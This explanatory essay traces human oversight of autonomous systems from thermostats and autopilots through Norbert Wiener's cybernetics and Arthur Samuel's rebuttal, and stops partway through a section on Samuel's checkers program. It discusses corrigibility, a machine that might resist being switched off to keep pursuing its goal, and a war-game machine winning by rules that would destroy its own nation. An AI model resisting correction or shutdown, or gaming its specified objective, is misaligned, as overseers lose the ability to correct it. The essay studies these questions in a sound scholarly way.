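# Human oversight and course correction of autonomous systems, from Norbert Wiener to modern AI control

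## What does it mean for people to oversee and correct a machine?

Human oversight means that people watch an autonomous system and have the knowledge, time and power to intervene in what it does. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include an aircraft autopilot, a car that steers itself, a program that sorts benefit claims, and an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The people in charge make a course correction when they change what a running system does or aims at, or stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early reason to want that power in 1960, when he argued that people who cannot interrupt a fast machine must be certain they gave it the right purpose.

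Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention whose sole goal is to lower the risks of using a system for a particular task. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's mere presence at a screen is not enough.

### Feedback, in a house and in a cockpit

Feedback is information about the results of an action, used to adjust the next action. The usual example is a thermostat set to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and the thermostat switches the heater on if the room is colder than the setting and off once it is warm enough. The heater changes the temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call it a loop. A boiler on a timer has no such loop. It runs for an hour every morning however warm or cold the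 house is, because no information about the temperature reaches the switch.

A thermostat can make up for a cold night or an open window, but not for a wrong setting. If someone sets it to 30 by mistake, it will hold the room at 30. If the sensor hangs above a radiator, the rest of the house stays cold even though every part works as designed. A person then has to notice the problem and adjust the dial, which closes a second feedback loop around the thermostat's own. Gaube and colleagues build their framework on the same nesting. An "oversight layer" surrounds a "task layer", which contains the machine and its work. Information flows out of the task layer as monitoring and back into it as intervention.

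An autopilot has more parts but the same structure. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes a turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot selects the heading with a knob. The system reads the aircraft's current heading and bank angle, calculates the direction and size of the turn, and chooses a bank angle, usually of 30 degrees or less. Small motors then move the control surfaces. The steps after the pilot selects the heading form the inner loop, which runs without the pilot's help.

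The pilot runs the outer loop, in what the FAA calls a "managerial role." The pilot checks that the selected mode has engaged, verifies that the aircraft is following the intended track, and stays ready to fly by hand. This is necessary because the inner loop covers only what its designers built into it, so the autopilot can endanger the aircraft even when nothing has broken. In heading mode, it does not follow a route the pilot programmed earlier, and will hold the selected heading until the aircraft runs out of fuel. If the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. Under US certification guidance, which the FAA quoted in a notice in the Federal Register (1999), at least one pilot should therefore monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. The FAA expected crews to notice unsafe performance and correct it in time.

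### Three kinds of intervention

A person who sees something wrong can approve or veto a single action, stop or override the running system, or change its goals or rules. A pilot can do something close to all three. The flight director calculates the necessary control movements and, when the autopilot is off, can display them as bars on a screen. The aircraft then follows a suggestion only if the pilot moves the controls. With the autopilot on, the pilot can disconnect it, or leave it running and turn the heading knob to give it a new goal.

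These interventions differ in their timing and consequences. A veto takes effect before any harm has occurred, but it leaves the machine unchanged, so the machine may propose the same thing a minute later. An override ends a course of action already under way. It can also create work, since a pilot who disconnects the autopilot must then fly the aircraft, and stopping a factory robot may stop the whole production line. A change of goals or rules affects every later action, but it cannot undo earlier ones and often takes longest to make. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the difference with medical scans. A radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report is overseeing the system in real time, while a designer who notices over many cases that the system is becoming less accurate, and retrains it, is protecting future patients.

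When a person intervenes also determines what they can know. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction and interrupting a run as separate positions, each with its own information, delay and workload. For instance, a user who approves an agent's plan to delete old files cannot see the later command that names the wrong folder. Approving the plan is a real intervention, but it does not prevent that error.

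### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role while a machine acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses the phrases in the same general sense for automated processes of any kind.

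The simplest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

- **In the loop:** the system acts only after a person approves, so it waits. An AI agent that drafts an email and asks its user before sending it works in this way.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so it carries on. The everyday case is a car that steers itself down a motorway under the eyes of its driver.
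- **Out of the loop:** nobody is there to approve or to watch. A thermostat heating an empty house is an example. Its owner chose the temperature, and so had a say in the goal, but has no part in what the heater does that afternoon.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines oversight more narrowly, following a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. A person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without them, while a person on the loop stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override its output. On this view, only the person on the loop oversees the system in the strict sense, since judging a system takes some independence from it. That point is sound, but most writers on AI agents also count approving an agent's actions as oversight. The wider usage is more practical, because a user who refuses an agent permission to send an email has corrected it.

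Official usage also varies. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Commission's guidelines define "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which they describe as often impossible or undesirable, and extend "on the loop" to include involvement in a system's design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance. People in this role notice harm to an individual late, if at all.

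People can oversee the same machine in several ways at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent always ask the user before taking an irreversible step, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally not before reading a file or searching the web. The user is then in the loop for a purchase and at most on the loop for a search. This selectivity is partly necessary because nobody can examine every step an agent takes in a long task.

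The phrases describe an arrangement, not how well it works. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. Something similar can happen to people in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, even though they still formally decide everything.

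### Five conditions for effective oversight

What, then, does a person need in order to make a difference? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things: the power to affect the system or its consequences, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. They arrive at these by analysis and not by experiment, and they leave the word "sufficient" open on purpose, because a factory robot and a tool that ranks university applicants call for different kinds of power and knowledge. For a study of fast machines it helps to divide the ground a little differently, with time and the machine's own behaviour as separate items. Oversight is then effective if

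1. the person has the information,
2. the person has the time,
3. the person has the means to act,
4. the person is competent and willing to use them, and
5. the machine does not work against the intervention.

Later sections test these five conditions one by one. The US rule for airliner autopilots, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), shows what each can mean in practice.

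**Information.** The person has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would do. The airliner rule requires a display of the autopilot's current mode. The position of the selector switch is not enough, because it shows what the pilot asked for, which may differ from what the system is doing. But more information does not always help. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong machine recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

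**Time.** The person must notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the machine causes irreversible harm. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may be unable to understand a warning in a few seconds, or to press an override that is available for only a split second. The airliner rule addresses this by restricting the autopilot, which may not create a hazardous deviation in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, provided the pilot starts to correct it within a reasonable period. In offices, where the time pressure comes from the volume of work, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes a maximum workload per shift and asks organisations to measure how quickly their operators react.

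**Means to act.** In an airliner, each pilot's control wheel must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot that the pilot can easily reach while flying. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Operators also need the authority to intervene, which matters as much as the hardware. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the formal right to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The checklist therefore includes a power to "stop the line" that operators can use without fear of reprisal.

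**Competence and willingness.** An overseer needs to know the task, pay attention and be motivated. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they argue, it makes the other conditions easier to meet, but in practice an employer has to find someone who has it and also meets those conditions. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, the problem was willingness. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override its debt notices, yet many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume. Design can reduce the skill needed to intervene. Under the airliner rule, disconnecting the autopilot, even in abnormal conditions,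 must not jolt the aircraft so badly that recovery demands exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

For people to correct a machine, it must not work against their intervention. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode can do so. If the pilot pushes or pulls on the controls without disconnecting it, the autopilot adjusts the trim, the setting that keeps the nose steady without constant pressure, in the opposite direction. The autopilot has no hostile purpose; its feedback loop holds an altitude and counteracts the pilot's force as it would a gust of wind. The FAA tells pilots either to leave the system alone or to switch it off, because attempts to "help" it have in some cases driven the trim to its limit and ended in a crash. The airliner rule forbids the autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it. AI researchers call the corresponding property corrigibility,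 meaning that a system lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down without resisting.

The conditions often fail together. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding it partly to limited transparency and partly to inadequate training. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. But one failed condition is enough to make oversight ineffective. A factory robot might have a button that stops it instantly, and an operator who is alert, well trained, free to halt the line and able to see a colleague leaning into the robot's path. If the robot's arm reaches the colleague in three tenths of a second and the operator needs half a second to press the button, the robot still hits the colleague. A slower arm might give the operator enough time to prevent this.

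## What did Wiener propose, and what was his argument?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), who taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919, came to the problem of control through anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be by then. During the Second World War, Wiener developed a mathematical theory of prediction to improve that aim. Steve Heims, who introduced a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writes that after this work Wiener could no longer pretend that mathematics was harmless. In January 1947, the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to send one of his wartime papers to an aircraft company working on guided missiles.

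After the war Wiener studied problems in biology with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and this work led to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took the name from the Greek word for a steersman. The website Technology and Society credits him with making communication engineering a rigorous science. His most useful idea for human oversight is that control requires messages in both directions. Wiener thought that anyone who gives an order, whether to a person or a machine, needs a message back showing that it has been understood and obeyed. His example of one-way communication is a music box, whose dancing figures take their pattern from the mechanism and send nothing back to it. People who start a machine and learn nothing more about it until it has finished are also giving one-way orders.

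### The genie and the three wishes

Wiener first applied this thinking to the dangers of learning machines in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay unpublished in his lifetime. According to dusan's *Norbert Wiener* (2013), a note on the archive site Monoskop, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times* asked him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age, disliked the draft and asked for another. Wiener rewrote it, but the newspaper did not pursue it. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012. The library's copy is an eight-page typescript marked as the third version.

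io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* quotes Wiener's warning that the new machines could upset the basis of industry and lower the economic value of factory workers. In a passage reprinted by Vice, Wiener discussed the control of machines that change their behaviour through experience. He wrote that every degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He added that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect it to be friendly.

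Wiener made two separate claims. The first is that a machine that chooses its own actions may choose one its owner dislikes. This almost follows from the meaning of independence, and Wiener repeated it with better and better support in everything he later wrote on the subject. The second is that the machine will also resist when its owner tries to stop it. This does not follow from independence, and he never gave a proper argument for it beyond the image of the genie.

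In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener uses chess to discuss dangerous machines. He describes a machine that examines every possibility two moves ahead and picks the move that leaves it in the best position, then a better one that also learns from a record of its past games. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that assesses military situations, and Wiener warned his readers to take this seriously. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had gone further in a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would treat politics as a game and make the state the best-informed player.

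Wiener replied that this machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a small group of people would use it to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised them. He also regarded an army or a corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" as a machine, and argued that anyone who asked either kind of machine the wrong questions would get wrong answers.

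The book also distinguishes "know-how", the skill of achieving a purpose, from "know-what", the skill of choosing one. Wiener thought that Americans had plenty of the first and little of the second. He then used two old stories to separate two kinds of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn resembles the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants three wishes to the letter. A father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that can learn resembles the genie in the other story. Its decisions may differ from those its owner would have made, and the owner may not even find them acceptable. Wiener recommended examining a machine's rules beforehand, but this helps less with a machine that learns, because some of its rules do not exist yet.

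Wiener distinguished between the preferences a designer gives a learning machine, which experience may alter, and the constraints, which it may not. If the rules of legal chess are only preferences, the machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely. Making the rules constraints keeps it playing chess while still letting it improve its tactics.

He also knew that correction can be too strong. When a patient with a certain injury to the cerebellum reaches for a glass of water, the hand swings wider and wider until the patient cannot lift the glass. Wiener attributed this tremor to excessive feedback. At his suggestion, an engineer named Henry Singleton built a small three-wheeled cart that steered towards a light. When the builders turned up the amplification of its steering signal, the cart swung more and more widely from side to side. Wiener did not apply the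 result to human supervisors, but they can overcorrect too. A manager who makes drastic changes to production in response to each week's sales figures may make it less stable than one who does nothing.

### The argument of 1960

Wiener gave his fullest argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from this assumption, that a machine's makers can interfere with it and change its policy whenever they like.

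Wiener countered the assumption with the example of machines that played checkers. The simplest kind gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and plays the legal move with the highest total. An opponent soon finds its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews the games it has played and works out which weights would have matched the wins best. *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) gives an illustration in which the machine might, for example, weight command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The machine then plays on with the new weights, and a trick that used to beat it may no longer work.

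After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these machines could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they escape "from the completely effective control" of their maker, and that they show originality in the weighting of their strategy as well as in their moves. The defeats show that a programmer may be unable to foresee what his program will do, since otherwise he could easily beat it, but not that he was unable to switch it off. Wiener later admitted that the programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, was no expert at checkers and could beat the machine again after some practice. Samuel rejected Wiener's whole interpretation, but the rest of the argument requires only that the maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.

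Wiener expected the gap to grow. A good chess player thinks about tactics, strategy, the considerations behind the strategy, and how much of the past record is still relevant. He compared these levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types, a hierarchy of classes, classes of classes, and so on. Existing machines had a rigid policy or were beginning to improve their policy by learning, and he saw no definite limit to how many levels later machines might reach. As machines gained levels, he expected their designers and operators to lose their grasp of many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions.

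Wiener next granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not do so until after the machine has finished, or even until generations later. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators, as long as it is faster. Their criticism of it may be sound but arrive too late to matter. He compared this with driving, where a car may run head-on into a wall before the driver has noticed the danger and reacted.

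Wiener argued that a better brake would not solve the problem. Human action, he wrote, is itself a feedback action, so the power to change a machine's course doesn't help people who lack the information to know when to use it. He illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the muscles and tendons send back no signals about the body's position. Ataxia can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. An operator who has a working off switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing is in a similar position.

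Two further examples show different causes of delay. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it, though he can see the room flooding. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had been forced to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In the other example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second example is more instructive because nothing in it happens quickly by human standards. The owner could have halted the machines on any working day, but the news from the market reached him too late. Wiener's argument therefore depends on how fast harm builds up compared with how fast information about it comes back.

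The factory also did exactly what its program required, and Wiener saw the same problem on a larger scale in nuclear war. He thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change so fast that the lessons would be obsolete. It would have to learn from a war game with artificial rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins the game but would destroy the nation, and a general watching it play would see only success.

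Wiener also argued from slavery that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and completely subservient, and that these qualities are incompatible. He thought a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master instead of obeying him. The same could happen with machines as they operate at higher levels, he thought, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. This argument is weaker than his others because the Greek slave's intelligence threatened his master only because the slave had wishes of his own, whereas the war-game machine is dangerous because it has only the goal its programmers gave it. The analogy does show that intelligence makes a servant harder to supervise, but Wiener needed a further reason to think that machines would work against their owners.

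Wiener concluded that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate about it incompletely, people should expect bad results. If people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete, he argued, they must make certain beforehand that the purpose they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire" and does more than resemble it.

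### Two remedies

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine, they must get its purpose right. People can therefore stay safe either by keeping the machine interruptible or by getting its purpose right before they start it. Wiener did not present these as alternatives, but his conclusion implies both, and later sections of this report follow each one.

Interrupting the bottle factory is easy. A weekly sales report and a manager with the authority to halt production would have saved the owner. Getting the purpose right looks easy too, since he could have set the program to maximise profit or to stop when the warehouse was full. But he would have thought of that instruction only if he had already imagined a glut, and his next oversight might concern the quality of the glass or a competitor's price. A machine that launches missiles is harder to interrupt, because people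 built it largely for its speed and would lose much of that benefit by slowing it to human speed. The outcome then depends on how they have defined victory.

Wiener returned to that definition in 1964 and found more reasons for distrust. He compared automation to the magic in old tales, which grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for or what they intend. A war-game machine will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the programmer has explicitly made survival part of victory. No expert could write that definition, because nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Those who did write it had motives for leaving things out. Wiener observed that people who assumed the least damage could present themselves as patriots, while generals, admirals and missile companies would lose much of their reason for existing if nuclear war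 turned out to be pointless. He thought badly formulated purposes had done limited harm in earlier times because people lacked the technical power to carry them very far.

### Feedback that "goes through us"

*God and Golem, Inc.*, which Wiener developed from lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris in 1962, also explains why the two remedies are unequal. People usually get what they want in stages. They reach an intermediate goal, compare it with what they expected, and change course if it disappoints them. In this process, Wiener wrote, "the feedback goes through us", so people can still turn back in time. If engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, catastrophe becomes much more likely. For example, homeowners renovating a kitchen might approve a drawing, then see the first cupboard on the wall and realise that the door will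 hit the oven. If the builder let nobody in until the work was complete, they would have to spot the problem in the drawing to avoid it.

Wiener concluded that designers of a goal-seeking machine have to foresee every step, whereas people who do a job themselves can look ahead a certain distance and then look again when new difficulties arise. It follows that interruption not only stops harm but is also the ordinary way people find out that they asked for the wrong thing. If a machine can't be interrupted, people have to state its purpose perfectly without their best means of testing it. Of the two remedies, keeping the machine interruptible therefore has the stronger claim to come first.

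Wiener gave the example of a car that drives itself using photoelectric sensors. He wrote that he would not want to be a passenger on its first trial run unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control" if he saw that it was heading for a tree. The handle is a good image of course correction because the passenger only needs to see the tree, and does not need to know how the devices work or why they have failed.

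Wiener's 1964 example of a passenger with a handle is incomplete by the standard he had set in 1960. The driver in the 1960 example had a brake and still hit the wall. A handle helps only if the passenger has enough warning to use it. A passenger watching an open road in daylight can see a distant tree in time, but at night, or while reading, the same passenger is in the position of the ataxic patient. Wiener did not connect the two car examples, and a reader who remembers only the later one will think he was asking for something simpler than he was.

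Wiener considered whether engineers could make the machine safe without human oversight. Many people at the time hoped "failsafe" devices would do this, above all to prevent accidental nuclear war. Engineers choose in advance how such a device will fail. For example, it is often much better for a broken pump to empty itself of water than to explode under pressure. Wiener approved of this technique for a particular danger that engineers already understand, but thought it nearly useless against one that nobody has recognised, since dangerous contingencies "do not bear a label on their face". He therefore called it perhaps necessary but emphatically not sufficient. His own examples show another limitation. The bottle factory and the war-game machine both follow their programs without breaking down, so a device that responds to malfunctions would not detect the danger.

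### The person as critic

A self-driving car needs a person only in an emergency. For other work, Wiener wanted people involved all the time because of how machines learn. A machine can learn checkers because anyone can tell who has won. It could not learn the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, because the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning has no meaning. Many useful activities fall between these two. Some results are better than others, but only a person can tell which, and nobody knows how to reduce that judgement to formal rules.

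Wiener's main example was machine translation, which the United States and the Soviet Union both hoped at the time to use to read each other's documents. He proposed a test that requires little judgement. One machine translates an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine translates it back into English, and a person who knows English checks whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. It would catch many errors, but a text might pass and still read badly in Danish. He did not believe that linguists could write rules good enough to replace the human reader, and he warned that when an important decision depends on a translation, even a small chance of error may have disproportionately serious consequences.

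He therefore recommended a mixed system, in which an expert human translator trains the machine as a schoolteacher trains pupils. The machine might one day need the teacher only for a refresher course, but the office would still keep a linguist whose judgement people could trust. The expert can also work during the translation, because the machine can offer many grammatical versions of each sentence and let the expert choose among them. The passenger with the handle has nothing to do until everything depends on him, whereas the expert routinely uses judgement on every sentence.

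Wiener thought the same reasoning applied at least as strongly to medicine. A machine may help pick out the elements a doctor will use in a diagnosis, but it does not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He predicted that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later produce much ill health and many deaths. He had no cases to cite, and he did not compare such a machine's errors with those doctors make by themselves. He objected to the policy being permanent as much as to the machine, since a policy that nobody reviews will not improve when medical knowledge does.

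Wiener's proposals rest on a rough division of labour between people and machines. Machines are faster and more uniform, but the human brain can work with vague ideas that nobody has yet defined, like those that go into poems, novels and paintings. Any computer of the time would have had to reject such ideas as formless. Since human purposes often begin this way, Wiener wanted to leave the judgement of results to people. His argument depends partly on the limits of the computers he knew, but also on a point that is independent of those limits, that people should decide what counts as a good result because the result is for them.

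### The wish to hand over responsibility

All this assumes that people want to keep the decision, and Wiener doubted that they always do. What he called the gadget worshipper admires machines because they are free from human limitations and make ideal subordinates who are quick, obedient and never reproachful. Wiener thought people also want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors, or on a mechanical device that they cannot fully understand but which has a "presumed objectivity". This motive was harder to prove in any particular case, but he thought it must play a considerable part. He found the same desire in castaways who draw lots to decide whom they will eat, in the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad think he may not have killed, and in the defence of Adolf Eichmann. He expected the official who pushes the button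 in the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in this way.

If Wiener is right, giving people a better way to interrupt a machine will not be enough, because some will be glad not to use it. A person who has the information, time and means to intervene may let the machine go on precisely because responsibility then seems to lie with the machine. Wiener argued that the person remains responsible, and had already written in 1954 that to throw one's responsibility onto a machine is to cast it to the winds "and to find it coming back seated on the whirlwind". His examples illustrate this wish to avoid responsibility, but he offered no measurements of how common it is.

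Wiener made the same case to a wider public in February 1964, in the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Asked whether machines might get the upper hand, he said that danger definitely existed and came from intellectual laziness. He estimated, apparently offhand, that people were using computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and complained that many bought a machine to supply intelligence they lacked. He mocked the attitude of "Leave it all to 'Tin Mike'". The military wanted systems that would tell it when to push the nuclear button, but Wiener wanted systems that would show what happens if someone pushes it under many different circumstances, and would "tell us when not to push the button". This is a good, practical proposal because it would use the machine's speed to inform the decision while leaving the decision itself to people.

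### Purposes that go out of date

Wiener thought that people would have to get the purpose right again and again, for whole societies as well as for machines. When hunger was the great threat and many children died, it made sense to tell people to be fruitful and multiply and to grow as much food as possible. Wiener argued that these maxims became dangerous once medicine improved and the population grew quickly. They had been correct when people chose them, but a machine that kept carrying them out after conditions changed would have done harm.

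Wiener used the biological term homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself in a steady state, for societies too. He wrote that people must eventually reconsider the basis of any such balance, and reassess science's contribution to it "every generation or so". He mainly criticized the economic doctrines of his day. The two sides in the Cold War were each trying to make permanent the ideas of either Karl Marx, who wrote in the middle of the first industrial revolution, or Adam Smith, who wrote at an even earlier stage of it. Wiener had made this argument in a 1961 article for a Soviet philosophy journal, whose editors printed it alongside a considerably longer Marxist rebuttal. He expected that an American journal would have treated him in much the same way. He said that he opposed rigidity and was neither for nor against communism.

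The 1960 paper gives the theoretical basis for this. Wiener noted that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A person is slow compared with a computer but fast compared with the development of science, in which 50 years are like a day in an individual's life, so a person sees too little of that development to know where it is going. Scientists therefore need to keep re-examining their belief that their work serves human ends, though they can do so only partly. Wiener advised people to use their imagination to look ahead, and not to assume that the faster they rush to use new powers, the better. The advice is sensible but vague, and he did not say who should carry out the review each generation or what power they should have to change anything.

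### What Wiener left out

Wiener's proposals for machines are just as vague. He gave no engineering specification for an interruptible system. He did not say what the passenger in the self-driving car should be able to see, how many seconds of warning would be enough, whether someone who has sat idle for an hour can take over at once, or what the car should do if the passenger lets go of the handle again. He also offered no method for stating a goal completely or testing it before use, apart from keeping a human critic nearby. His distinction between preferences and constraints comes closest to a design rule, though he applied it only to the rules of chess. An engineer could extend it by making obedience to the handle a constraint, so that nothing the machine learns can weaken it.

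His evidence was also thin, because most of the machines he was writing about did not exist yet. He had one program that learned to beat its author, some neurology, and several well-chosen stories. This is enough to show that a person can have the power to stop a machine and still fail to prevent harm, but not how often this will happen or with which machines.

Wiener's largest omission was that he did not ask whether a machine that pursues a goal, and can foresee being switched off, might act to prevent this simply because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The idea of a machine working against the person who tries to stop it was clearly available to him, since his genie of 1949 will not willingly go back into its bottle and his clever slave gets the better of his master. Yet when he explained how people lose control, he almost always blamed human slowness, ignorance, laziness or ambition.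 In the 1964 interview he said that if people turned out to be less smart than their machines, this would be suicide and not assassination. Every machine in his detailed examples would stop if someone reached the switch in time.

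## Why did Wiener's critics think machines were already under control?

Four months after Wiener's paper appeared, *Science* printed a reply from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main evidence. Samuel denied that the program gave anyone a reason to fear machines.

Arthur L. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it does not work by magic, "does not possess a will", and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

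If this is right, people need no special safeguard against a machine forming preferences of its own. A thermostat may hold the wrong temperature because its owner chose badly, but nobody worries that it will come to prefer another one. On Samuel's view, a computer is a far more complicated device of the same sort, and its owner must give it the right instructions and watch for faults, as with any machinery. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

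*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modify them, and even to design more powerful machines. But he thought a machine could do none of this until a person had shown it how, and that person would first have to understand the task better than anyone had before. Samuel held that instructing a machine in intelligence takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine is to simulate. This is the best part of his case because it does not depend on the limits of the computers of 1960, and it implies that people's control will grow along with machines' abilities.

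He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of its makers. Too little was known about the brain's connections to copy them, and he guessed that success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would also cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. He miscalculated, because 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, the numbers he gives for the brain, would cost about $10 billion at those prices. Ignorance of the wiring was a real obstacle, but the cost was a much smaller one than *Fortune*'s readers would have thought.

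In the 1860s the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would evolve beyond people and rule them. Wiener complained that many people dismissed Butler because they assumed a machine must always obey its maker. He granted that the machines of Butler's day were less dangerous because they supplied only power, but argued that the assumption had become unsafe now that machines also handled thought and communication. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press then presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. The comparison suited Wiener's critic Arthur Samuel, because a prophecy of machines taking over is much easier to ridicule than an argument about delayed information.

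### Samuel's verdict in 1981

Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he wrote comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on a 1952 essay by Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised the essay as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 paper. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

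By then computers had done much good and had not taken control of anybody, which gives the verdict some support. However, Wiener had warned about machines that learn and that act too fast for people to interrupt, and by Samuel's own account the world had not yet tried much of what worried him. Samuel observed that people used computers mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized".

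Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calmer in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel thought new chips with up to a million circuit elements were making this belief obsolete. In drafts saved a day after the first file, he wrote that such developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, though he did not mean that Wiener would have been right. In one draft he complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". The complaint has some merit, since blaming a machine can excuse the people who built it or chose to rely on it, and Wiener had made much the same point about gadget worshippers.

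### What did the checkers program contain?

It is easy to say what someone has specified in advance for a thermostat, but harder for Samuel's own checkers program. Checkers has too many lines of play for any computer to search them all, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up their weighted features.

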